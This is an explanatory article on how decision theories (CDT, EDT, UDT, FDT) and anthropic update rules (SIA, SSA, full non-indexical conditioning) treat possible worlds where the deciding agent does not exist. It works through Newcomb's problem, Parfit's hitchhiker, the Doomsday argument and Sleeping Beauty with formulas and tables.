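# How decision theories weigh possible worlds in which the deciding agent does not exist

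## Background: absent agents and the main decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. The agent usually lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability and a value, and takes the option with the best average. This works well when the agent exists in every world on its list. Some lists also include worlds where the agent does not exist, and decision theorists disagree about how much those worlds should count.

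Suppose an engineer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she builds an agent and asks it to give up 10 units of something it values. If it lands tails, she builds nothing, but she studies the agent's blueprint and predicts whether it would have given up the 10 units. If she predicts that it would have, she gives 100 units to a cause the agent would have cared about.

The coin lands heads, and the agent is asked to pay. It knows the coin landed heads, because on tails there would be no agent to ask. Tails therefore seems ruled out, and paying seems to be a loss of 10. But before the toss, tails had a probability of one half, and a design that pays had an average gain of 45 (half of 100 minus half of 10), which was better than the prospects of a design that refuses. Whether the agent should pay depends on how much weight the tails outcome should still have in its decision.

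A possible world is a complete way things could be, as far as anyone could tell at the start. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe. An instance is one run of a decision procedure, whether in the original agent, a copy, a simulation or one awakening among several. An absent world is a possible world in which the deciding agent never exists or never reaches the choice in question.

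### Three kinds of absence

Sometimes the agent never exists, as when the engineer's coin lands tails. The same is true of the rejected designs in *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a thought experiment in which a god called Prometheus reviews blueprints for human embryos and creates only those that please him.

In other worlds the agent exists but never reaches the choice. The best-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers, in which an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and leaves behind anyone she expects not to pay. Only an agent who reaches the city has to decide whether to pay. In a milder version from *SUDT*, a post about decisions of this kind, each person has a 1 in 1,000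 chance of being asked a question if a coin lands heads and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance if it lands tails. Anyone who is asked therefore ends up with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of heads.

The last kind of absence occurs when an agent's existence ends early. If somebody switches an agent off on Tuesday, it is present for Monday's choice but absent for Wednesday's. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, include such endings in their definition of a decision problem, in which the process moves from state to state until it reaches a terminal state, where the agent collects its utility and makes no further choices. An agent can causally affect this kind of absence, because its choice on Monday can cause the shutdown on Tuesday. It has no such influence over the other two kinds, since the hitchhiker in the city cannot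 causally affect the driver's decision and the engineer's agent cannot causally affect the coin.

### Four rules for choosing

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for rival decision theories. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing, and nobody can now change the contents.

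| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

EDT(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, and the sum runs over possible outcomes o. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box.

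Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The philosopher David Lewis wrote it this way:

CDT(a) = Σ P(K) · U(K and a)

Each K is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. CDT differs from EDT only in that the probability of K does not vary with the act. If the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is p, one-boxing scores $1,000,000p and two-boxing scores $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever p is.

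The contrast is familiar from statistics. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the EDT quantity as E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. The CDT quantity is E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent do a.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent follow the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior, whatever it has since learned. Wei Dai proposed the idea in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the later version of the formula:

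UDT(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

In this formula, f is a policy, E is a history of everything that happens across the worlds the agent cares about, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. The formula does not include the agent's observation. The agent first finds the best f, then looks at what it has observed and does what f prescribes for that observation.

Dai's first version scored single responses instead of whole policies, and the encyclopedia-style entry *Updateless Decision Theory* uses an example to explain the problem. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20, but it gets the money only if it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If the agent scores only its response to heads, and expects that it would choose $10 on tails, it may choose $10. Comparing whole policies avoids this problem, because choosing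 $20 on both heads and tails is the best policy.

Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision function everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that function. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as

FDT = the act a that maximises E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

where V is utility, P is the agent's probabilities, G is a map of what depends on what, and "do" marks an intervention: set this variable to a and recompute everything downstream. A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of a piece of mathematics, and the predictor's forecast lies downstream of that output as well. The observation x picks out which output to vary, and the agent does not use it to rule out worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to construct G in general, and they call this perhaps the largest open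 problem for their theory.

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing that its choice could depend on, so policies differ only in the act they choose. UDT and FDT therefore assign the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

| Theory | What differs between the options compared | Probabilities used | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act and its effects | Updated on observation | Two boxes |
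| EDT | The act and everything it is evidence for | Updated on observation | One box |
| UDT | The whole policy | Prior | One box |
| FDT | The decision function's output, wherever it occurs | Prior | One box |

The predictor can be far from perfect. If its accuracy is R for both kinds of chooser, EDT favours one box when R × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which happens when R is above 0.5005. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a learning agent picks a probability of one-boxing and a predictor of adjustable accuracy reads that policy. The agent found the best policy throughout the range from pure guessing to perfect prediction. Its designers had given it a correct model of the rewards, so the result shows what policy selection leads to in this game, not that policy selection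 is the right standard.

Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on which choice is right, and argues for two-boxing in every version that someone could stage with present technology. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the two-boxer's reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them richer. Likewise, one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them before they chose. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the choice she foresees, not the reasoning behind it, so any agent can collect the million by being predictably a one-boxer.

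Sjölander seems right that at least part of this dispute arises because decision theorists keep claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. One side evaluates the act given that the boxes are already filled, while the other evaluates the disposition to act from a point before the predictor examined the agent.

### Judging before and after learning

Judging a choice ex ante means using the probabilities from before the agent learned anything, including that it exists. Updating means replacing those priors with probabilities conditional on what the agent has learned. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes an updateful EDT agent as taking the act that is best under its current, conditional probabilities, and an updateless one as taking the act specified by the policy that is best under some prior.

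The two judgements can differ widely, as they do in the hitchhiker case. If death in the desert counts as a loss of $1,000,000 and the driver predicts both payers and refusers with 99% accuracy, a policy of paying has an ex ante expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. A policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Once the agent reaches the city and updates, it rules out the worlds in which it was left in the desert, so paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. UDT and FDT agents still pay at this point, but CDT and EDT agents refuse. Since the driver can usually tell that they will refuse, most CDT and EDT agents never reach the city.

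Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that policy selection can't do worse than updating first. An agent that selects policies can choose to respond to every observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy. The argument is sound if ex ante value is the right measure. Someone who thinks that an agent should act on everything it knows will reject that measure and say that the hitchhiker, once in the city, is right to refuse to pay, however useful it would have been to be unable to refuse.

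The term "ex ante" is also somewhat ambiguous. Cooper and colleagues describe it as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point, and they warn that for a CDT agent this can depend on which point is chosen. If Newcomb's predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent planning ahead at any age would still plan to take both boxes, because the prediction had already been made. The problem is worse for an agent that might never have existed, because there was no earlier point at which it could have committed to anything. The ex ante view must then be either hypothetical or the view of whoever designed the agent.

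### Four settings

How a decision procedure treats an absent world comes down to four settings: the world's prior weight, whether the agent updates on its own existence, whether its choice bears on that existence, and what value it gives to absence. With just two worlds, one with the agent and one without, a single formula holds all four:

V(a) = [ p(a) · U₁(a) + k · (1 − p(a)) · U₀(a) ] / [ p(a) + k · (1 − p(a)) ]

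Here p(a) is the prior probability that the agent exists if it chooses a, U₁(a) is the utility of the world with the agent, and U₀(a) is the utility of the world without it. k is 1 if the agent keeps the world without it at its prior weight, and 0 if the agent drops that world after learning of its own existence.

In the engineer's coin toss, p is one half whatever the agent does. Paying gives U₁ = −10 and U₀ = 100, and refusing gives 0 in both worlds. Paying therefore scores 45 if k = 1 and −10 if k = 0, while refusing scores 0 in either case. The prior probability of tails affects the choice only for an agent that counts the absent world (k = 1), which should pay if that probability was above 1 in 11.

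Often k makes no difference. If the choice affects neither the chance of existing nor anything that happens in the absent world, that world adds the same amount to every option's value and doesn't change the ranking. Dai noted in the original post on UDT that the agent can ignore worlds that never run it and don't depend on its output, without setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest.

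In a variant of this case, the engineer tosses no coin and builds the agent only if she predicts that it will hand over the 10 units. Her predictions are right 90% of the time. Existing is worth 50 to the agent, so it gets 40 if it pays and 50 if it refuses. We assume for now that absence is worth 0. An agent that has updated on its existence compares 40 with 50 and refuses. An agent that still counts the world where it is absent also refuses if it treats p, its probability of existing, as fixed, on the causal ground that she has already built it. If it instead lets p vary with its choice, it pays, because the expected value is 0.9 × 40 = 36 for paying and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for refusing.

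That last answer depends on assigning absence a value of zero. If absence instead has value v, paying is worth 36 + 0.1v and refusing is worth 5 + 0.9v, so the agent should refuse once v exceeds 38.75. None of the four theories specifies v, which has to come from the agent's preferences. An agent that is nearly indifferent between existing and not existing has little reason to pay for having been built.

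## Updating on the fact that one exists

When an agent updates on its own existence, the weight of the worlds in which it does not exist must go to the worlds that remain, and there are several ways to divide it. This problem did not arise in the engineer's coin toss because only one world was left. It arises when several worlds contain someone in the agent's position and some contain many more such people than others.

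"I exist, in this room" is a self-locating belief, one about who, where or when one is, unlike "Someone exists in a room like this", which describes the world. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, warn that there is no settled method for learning from self-locating evidence, and that every precise rule they know of faces serious objections. They add that the prior, which stands for how plausible each world is before any evidence comes in, can't be anyone's actual past opinion, since it leaves open whether any agents exist.

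### Four update rules

Let Pr(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let n(w) be the number of observers in w who have exactly the agent's evidence. Let r(w) be the number of observers in the agent's reference class, the group from which it treats itself as a random draw. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gives formulas for the two best-known rules, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) and the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA):

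SIA: P(w) ∝ Pr(w) · n(w)

SSA: P(w) ∝ Pr(w) · n(w) / r(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent works out the right-hand side for each world and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1.

SSA needs a reference class. A wide one might contain all observers. The minimal one contains only those who share the agent's evidence, so r(w) equals n(w) and the rule shrinks to

Minimal SSA: P(w) ∝ Pr(w) if n(w) > 0, and 0 otherwise

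Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes to replace both assumptions. Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), the agent conditions on everything it remembers, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists":

FNC: P(w) ∝ Pr(w) · P(someone has exactly my memories | w)

If three equally likely worlds contain 0, 1 and 10 observers, all with the same evidence, the self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the worlds' priors by 0, 1 and 10. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) multiplies them by 0, 1/1 and 10/10.

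| Observers in the world | Prior | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

The empty world gets zero credence under either rule. The wide and minimal versions of SSA give the same result here only because everyone has the same evidence. They give different results in an example from Isaacs and colleagues. World A has one person, in a black room. World B has one person, in a white room. World C has two people in black rooms and one in a white room. The worlds are equally likely, and the agent finds itself in a black room.

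| Rule | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| SSA, all observers | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Minimal SSA | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

All three rules eliminate World B because nobody there has the agent's evidence. SIA favours World C because it has two people in black rooms, and wide SSA favours World A because everyone there is in a black room.

The probabilities FNC gives depend on how much detail a hypothesis specifies. In a completely specified world, someone either has these memories or doesn't, and FNC matches minimal SSA. But most hypotheses leave the details of people's lives open. If a hypothesis predicts N observers, each with a tiny chance ε of having exactly these memories, the chance that at least one has them is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is almost exactly Nε and so proportional to N, as in SIA. In the first example, FNC therefore gives probabilities of 0, 1/2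 and 1/2 if the ten observers are exact copies, but very nearly 0, 1/11 and 10/11 if they are ordinary people with different pasts.

Neal shows why the conditioning has to be "full". An experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely, and each subject tosses a coin three times alone. One subject gets heads, tails, tails. If she conditions only on someone having got that sequence, her probability that there is one subject falls from 0.05 to 0.0093, and her probability that there are twenty rises to 0.069. That can't be right, because any other sequence would have changed her probabilities by the same amount. If she conditions on her entire memory, the probability of n subjects is very close to n/210, whichever sequence she got. She would get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit her.

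Under minimal SSA, an agent rules out the worlds in which it does not exist and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Carlsmith gives a case where this updates too little. God tosses a fair coin and makes ten people either way. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue, and on tails, all ten get red. A person who sees that their own jacket is red should suspect tails, and both SIA and wide SSA put the probability of heads at 1/11. Minimal SSA leaves it at 1/2, because someone with a red jacket was bound to exist either way. The same flaw threatens ordinary science. In a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, including the misleading ones, so the fact that someone observed a result gives an agent almost no evidence. FNC also has this weakness when there are exact duplicates, and Neal restricts the method to universes small enough that duplicates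 are unlikely.

### How likely was I to exist?

DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, breaks the disputed quantity into parts. The agent wants the probability that it would observe x if w were the real world. First it must exist in w, then it must be some particular observer there, and that observer must observe x:

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) · Σ P(I am observer i | I exist, w) · [observer i observes x]

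The square bracket is 1 if observer i observes x and 0 if not, so nobody disputes its value. Suppose that an agent which knows only that it exists is equally likely to be any of the N(w) observers in world w. The sum is then n(w)/N(w), and the only factor left to settle is P(I exist | w).

If the agent was certain to exist in any world with the right conditions, that probability is 1 and the result is SSA with all observers as the reference class. If its chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, the probability is c · N(w) for some constant c. N(w) then cancels, leaving c · n(w), which is SIA. Neal had already noted this cancellation, which explains why SIA doesn't depend on the reference class, provided the class includes everyone with the agent's evidence. Rejecting the assumption of equal likelihood gives minimal SSA, on which "I" refers to one particular person who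 had no chance of being anybody else.

The case for a growing chance is easiest to see when there is a real pool of candidates, as with Neal's experimental subjects. If the experimenter recruits n of M possible subjects, each has an n/M chance of being recruited. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to existence itself by imagining that God draws possible people from a hat. A world with more people in the agent's situation requires more draws, so the agent is more likely to be drawn. Carlsmith concedes that the story relies on suspicious metaphysical assumptions, and that it becomes unclear if the hat holds infinitely many possible people.

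A tidier version treats the agent as a random sample from all possible people, weighted by how likely each is to exist, but it doesn't specify how many times to apply the weighting. Suppose God creates one person on heads and two on tails. The first weighting lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Tails is now more likely, so the people it would create are more likely to exist, and weighting again lowers heads to 1/5, then to 1/9, and on towards zero. A supporter of SIA can insist on weighting only once, but the sampling account gives no reason to stop there.

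The case for treating one's existence as certain does not need the picture of possible people being drawn from a hat. A world either contains someone with this perspective or it doesn't, and if it does, it is hard to say what would be missing if that person were not "me". DiGiovanni finds this reading somewhat more compelling, though he considers both defensible. Carlsmith objects that SSA also needs a strange story, in which God first ensures that the agent exists, then places it at random in a reference class that includes people it knows it is not.

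Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a reasoner called Alice and multiply the probability that someone with all her particulars exists by the probability that she is the one "selected" from the observers there are. If there are M observers and each has a small probability ε of matching her particulars, the first factor is about εM and the second is 1/M. The product is about ε for any M of at least 1, so Alice learns from her existence only that the world contains at least one observer. They call this method full indexical conditioning. They stress that the selection need not be a physical process, just as each of three doors in a game show can deserve a probability of 1/3 even if the host didn't pick the winning door at random.

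Their first factor grows with population, as a supporter of SIA would want. But the second depends on the assumption that exactly one observer is selected in any world that has observers, however many there are. This assumption restores the certain-existence answer, and the result is SSA. Someone who thinks that each extra person was an extra chance to exist has no reason to accept the assumption.

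### The firing squad

Some philosophers deny that one's own existence can be evidence for anything, since nobody could observe their own nonexistence. Elliott Sober used this point against the argument that a designer must have adjusted the constants of physics to allow life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fine-tuning, Sober takes our existence as given. The probability that the constants permit life is then 1 with or without a designer, so observing that they do favours neither side.

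John Leslie's firing squad is the standard counterexample. A squad of marksmen all fire at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, yet it seems absurd to deny that his survival is a reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Suppose that before the shots he put the chance of a deliberate miss at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that marksmen aiming to kill would all miss at 1 in a million. After he survives, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that they meant to miss. Sober's method would leave the odds at 999 to 1 against a deliberate miss.

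Jonathan Weisberg argues that Sober's mistake lies in what he treats as background. The selection effect is only the conditional that *if* we exist, the constants must be right, so the fact that we exist remains available as evidence. Matthew Kotzen similarly treats the selection effect as part of the evidence. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* also rejects the observation-bias objection.

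All four update rules give the same result for the prisoner. They drop the worlds in which he died, and those worlds held nearly all the probability of the hypothesis "they aimed to kill". Dropping worlds in which the agent is absent therefore favors some hypotheses over others, even for an agent that thinks it was certain to exist wherever it could. For the same reason, a learning agent that keeps surviving will grow more confident that it is safe.

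The prisoner, however, existed before the shots and had opinions about his chances, whereas an agent that might never have existed had no earlier opinions. Bradley Monton points out that the prior for such an agent has to belong to an imaginary reasoner who is unaware of being alive, which the encyclopedia calls somewhat bizarre. Sober's argument still seems to fail despite this difference. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be working or faulty, and that it builds an agent for certain if it works and 1% of the time if it is faulty. Engineers who see an agent come out should put the odds at 100 to 1 that the machine works. The agent knows everything they know, so it would be odd for it to stay at even odds just because it is the agent that was built.

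The inference is harder to assess when there may be many machines. Ian Hacking compared people who infer many universes from the existence of life to a gambler who sees a double six and concludes that there must have been many earlier rolls. The number of other rolls doesn't affect the probability of this one, and Roger White argued that the number of other universes likewise doesn't affect the probability that *this* one has life. Isaacs and colleagues reply that people don't know which universe they are in, so even if Universe One had a 1 in 1,000 chance of life, "my universe has life" need not have had that prior probability.

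They show that SIA and both forms of SSA make life evidence for many universes. If each universe has an independent chance p of life, the existence of life somewhere multiplies the odds of m universes over one by

(1 − (1 − p)^m) / p

With p at 1 in 1,000 and m at 1,000, an agent that counts itself certain to exist wherever there is life updates by a factor of about 632, while SIA gives a factor of 1,000. A lifeless universe has no observers, whereas Hacking's gambler would have seen the dice whatever they showed.

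### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA comes from Nick Bostrom. In his thought experiment, cosmologists have narrowed the options to two theories that fit the data equally well, one implying a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. They plan a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them it is unnecessary because the more populous theory is already a trillion times likelier. Even if the experiment produced a result a million times more probable under the less populous theory, the philosopher would still consider the more populous one a million times likelier.

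Carlsmith replies that nobody should be certain of SIA itself, and that a philosopher who gives SSA a 10% chance will end up with far less extreme confidence. He also thinks it is a little unfair to picture the philosopher losing bet after bet, since that will almost never happen if SIA is right. He admits that these points don't fully answer the objection. His main reply is that extreme confidence is hard to avoid under any rule, and he shows this with another coin toss. On heads, God creates one person in a red jacket. On tails, God creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue jackets.

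| Credence in heads | SIA | SSA, all people | Minimal SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights off, jacket unseen | about 1 in a million | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lights on, jacket red | 1/2 | almost 1 | 1/2 |

Someone who might be any of the people should consider a red jacket about a million times more likely on heads than on tails. Seeing a red jacket when the light comes on should therefore shift the odds by a factor of about a million, so the odds must be extreme either before or after. Minimal SSA gives 1/2 both times only because it doesn't count the jacket's color as evidence. The Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment corresponds to the lights being off.

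Carlsmith then changes the cosmology so that SSA gives the presumptuous answer. In this version, Earth is known to be at the center of a finite sphere of space, and the theories disagree about the sphere's size. People on Earth know that they are none of the extra observers in the bigger sphere, so SIA doesn't change the odds, and scientists can settle the question by experiment. Wide SSA favors the smaller sphere because people on Earth would be a much larger share of all observers in it, so the philosopher is now certain that the sphere is small.

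FNC does no better when Brewer and colleagues apply it to Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows little beyond the fact that she exists. Starting from a prior that spreads her credence evenly over orders of magnitude, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Under their own rule, she learns only that the chance of observers arising at a given site is probably not much below one divided by the number of sites.

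Even minimal SSA can yield extreme conclusions when the evidence is detailed. Isaacs and colleagues compare a single universe with a collection of 10^100 universes, giving the collection a prior of one in a million. If someone reads a long book, the chance that anybody anywhere reads exactly those words is tiny in both cases but nearly 10^100 times larger in the collection, so the odds in its favor become about 10^94 to 1. Wide SSA avoids this because the expected *share* of observers who read that book is about the same in both cases. Isaacs and colleagues are uncomfortable with such results but don't consider the discomfort decisive.

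Neal thinks the more populous theory deserves the extra credence if the theories agree about the size of the universe and differ in how densely observers fill it. If they differ about the size of the universe, Neal thinks the case is too extreme to support a clear conclusion. This seems the weakest of the replies, since the philosopher uses the same formula in both cases and Neal offers no alternative number. Carlsmith's reply is stronger, though it shows only that other views share SIA's problem.

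### The Doomsday argument

With the lights on, SSA produces the extreme credence. The real-world version concerns human extinction. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all, if extinction comes early, or 200 trillion, if it comes late, and that ordinary evidence about wars, pandemics and other risks gives early extinction a probability of 10%. Under SSA with all humans as the reference class, someone alive today had a one in 200 billion chance of being the particular human they are if extinction is early, and a one in 200 trillion chance if it is late. This multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000 and raises its probability from 10% to about 99%.

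Under SIA the probability stays at 10%. Both futures contain exactly one person with this evidence, so n(w) is the same in each. Neal's FNC gives 10% as well.

Leslie and others defend the Doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues accept its central step, that if N is the total number of humans, the probability of one's evidence is proportional to 1/N as long as N is at least one's own place in the birth order, now roughly 50 billion. Critics reply that the last human alive could apply the same argument to the past and conclude that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept this too, but respond that any statistical method misleads someone who gets unusual data. They also expect the last human to have much better evidence about the past than we have about the future.

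Neal objects that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. Brewer and colleagues respond that different classes answer different questions. If *Homo sapiens* makes up a fraction f of the genus *Homo*, then Alice's share of the genus is f times her share of the species. She can use her place in the birth order of each group to draw one conclusion about the species and another about the genus, and the two don't contradict each other. Brewer and colleagues require only that the reference class be at least as large as the group the question is about.

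Carlsmith objects that SSA makes an agent's credences depend on the choice of reference class. In one of his cases, God tosses a fair coin and makes one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. A human who counts chimpanzees in the reference class gives heads a probability of 1/11, and one who doesn't gives it 1/2, although both are answering the same question about how the coin landed. Carlsmith also objects that SSA makes it matter whether other people were killed or never created. If God makes nine others and then kills them, they still count towards the reference class, so the survivor makes up only a tenth of it. If God never makes them, the one person who exists makes up the whole class, even though in either case that person knows they are none of the nine.

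Bostrom describes a stranger consequence of SSA in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer walks past the cave this morning, which would ordinarily have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If no deer comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people among, say, 2 billion, and under SSA the chance of being that early is one in a billion. Under SSA, the odds that a deer will come are therefore about 100,000 to 1 in favor.

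Bostrom defends part of this, arguing that Adam's resolution would be a sign of the deer and not a cause, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. An outsider who isn't in the reference class would still put the chance at 1 in 10,000. If anyone had really tried the scheme, no deer would have come, and Adam's expectation would have been reasonable but mistaken. Bostrom still finds the remaining conclusions repugnant enough to give up a reference class of all observers, and he lets the class vary with the reasoner's situation. Carlsmith calls it ad hoc to pick a class because it avoids the bad results. SSA can also produce confidence about how a fair coin will land before anyone has tossed it, which Carlsmith regards as worse than anything the Presumptuous Philosopher believes.

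In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom proposes that such arguments are more rigorous the less they require of the reference class. The firing squad argument requires almost nothing of it, since the prisoner reaches the same odds with any class that has the same size in every world where he survives. The Doomsday argument requires a class that includes people in the far future, and anyone who leaves them out can keep the original 10%.

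## Sleeping Beauty: credences, bets and sure losses

Much of the debate about self-locating belief concerns a puzzle in which the agent certainly exists but doesn't know how often it will wake. On Sunday, researchers tell a woman called Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, what credence should she have that the coin landed heads?

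Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000, and David Lewis for 1/2 in 2001. Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers.

### One third or one half

In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) sets out Elga's argument in two steps. First, if Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, so she should give those two wakings equal credence. Second, she wakes on Monday either way, so the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night. If she learned on waking that it was Monday, she would be predicting a fair toss that hadn't happened yet, and should give heads 1/2. She should therefore give the Monday waking on heads the same credence as the Monday waking on tails. All three possible wakings then have equal credence, and only one involves heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

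Lewis argues that Beauty should keep her credence in heads at 1/2 when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up whatever the coin did, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. A third group, the double halfers, say that her credence should stay at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
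|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If each waking counts as an observer, these are the answers of SIA, SSA and minimal SSA.

Every position in the table has a drawback. Widstam (2020) explains in *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty* that Lewis keeps the rule that credences change only with relevant evidence, but his Beauty can end up 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads before anyone has tossed it. Elga matches Beauty's credence to the chances of a future toss, but his Beauty stays at 1/2 on Sunday even though she knows she will drop to 1/3 on Monday. Double halfers avoid both results by giving up ordinary conditioning. Under ordinary conditioning, Beauty's credence in heads should rise when she learns that it is Monday, because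 this rules out part of the tails possibility and none of the heads possibility.

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends Lewis's answer and objects that Elga's second step brings in extra information. If the researchers toss the coin on Sunday, learning that it is Monday doesn't tell Beauty that the toss is still to come. Zhang then calculates that she should give heads 2/3 after learning that it is Monday, but the calculation starts by assigning 1/2 to "heads and Monday", which is what the two sides disagree about.

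Barlow has a version of the step that works no matter when the coin is tossed. Suppose someone outside the experiment phones Beauty on Monday and she answers. Both then know that she is awake on Monday, and neither knows anything else that bears on the coin, so they should have the same credence in heads. The caller's should be 1/2, because Beauty was going to wake on Monday either way. Barlow proves that this principle of agreement, together with indifference between wakings in the same world, leads to the thirder's credences. Lewis's followers have to say that Beauty and the caller can share everything they know and still disagree. This seems a better argument for 1/3 than the popular one that, over many repetitions, a third of all wakings follow heads. Zhang reasonably answers the popular argument with a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails, in which a third of the winnings come from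 heads even though the coin is fair.

### When Beauty may never wake

In the original problem, waking rules out no worlds for Beauty. *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* (White 2006) replaces each scheduled waking with a device that has a chance c of waking her. If c is below 1, she may sleep through the whole experiment. The worlds in which she does are absent worlds, because she never faces the question about the coin.

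A halfer conditions on the fact that she wakes at least once. The device runs once on heads, so the chance of this is c. It runs twice on tails, so the chance is 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c². With a fair coin,

P(heads | awake at least once) = c / (c + 2c − c²) = 1 / (3 − c)

A thirder instead gives equal weight to each scheduled waking and multiplies each by its chance of happening:

P(heads | awake now) = c / (c + c + c) = 1/3

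| Chance c that the device works | Halfer's credence in heads | Thirder's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0.333 | 0.333 |

White used this as an objection to thirders. He argued that Beauty's credence should depend on c, because c affects how much more likely she is to wake at least once on tails than on heads. In his example, a device that has a 10% chance of working each time runs once on heads and on 25 successive days on tails, so Beauty's chance of waking at least once is 10% on heads and about 93% on tails. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/26, the same as if the device always worked and Beauty was sure to wake either way. A halfer's credence in heads is about 0.10 with this device and 1/2 with one that always works.

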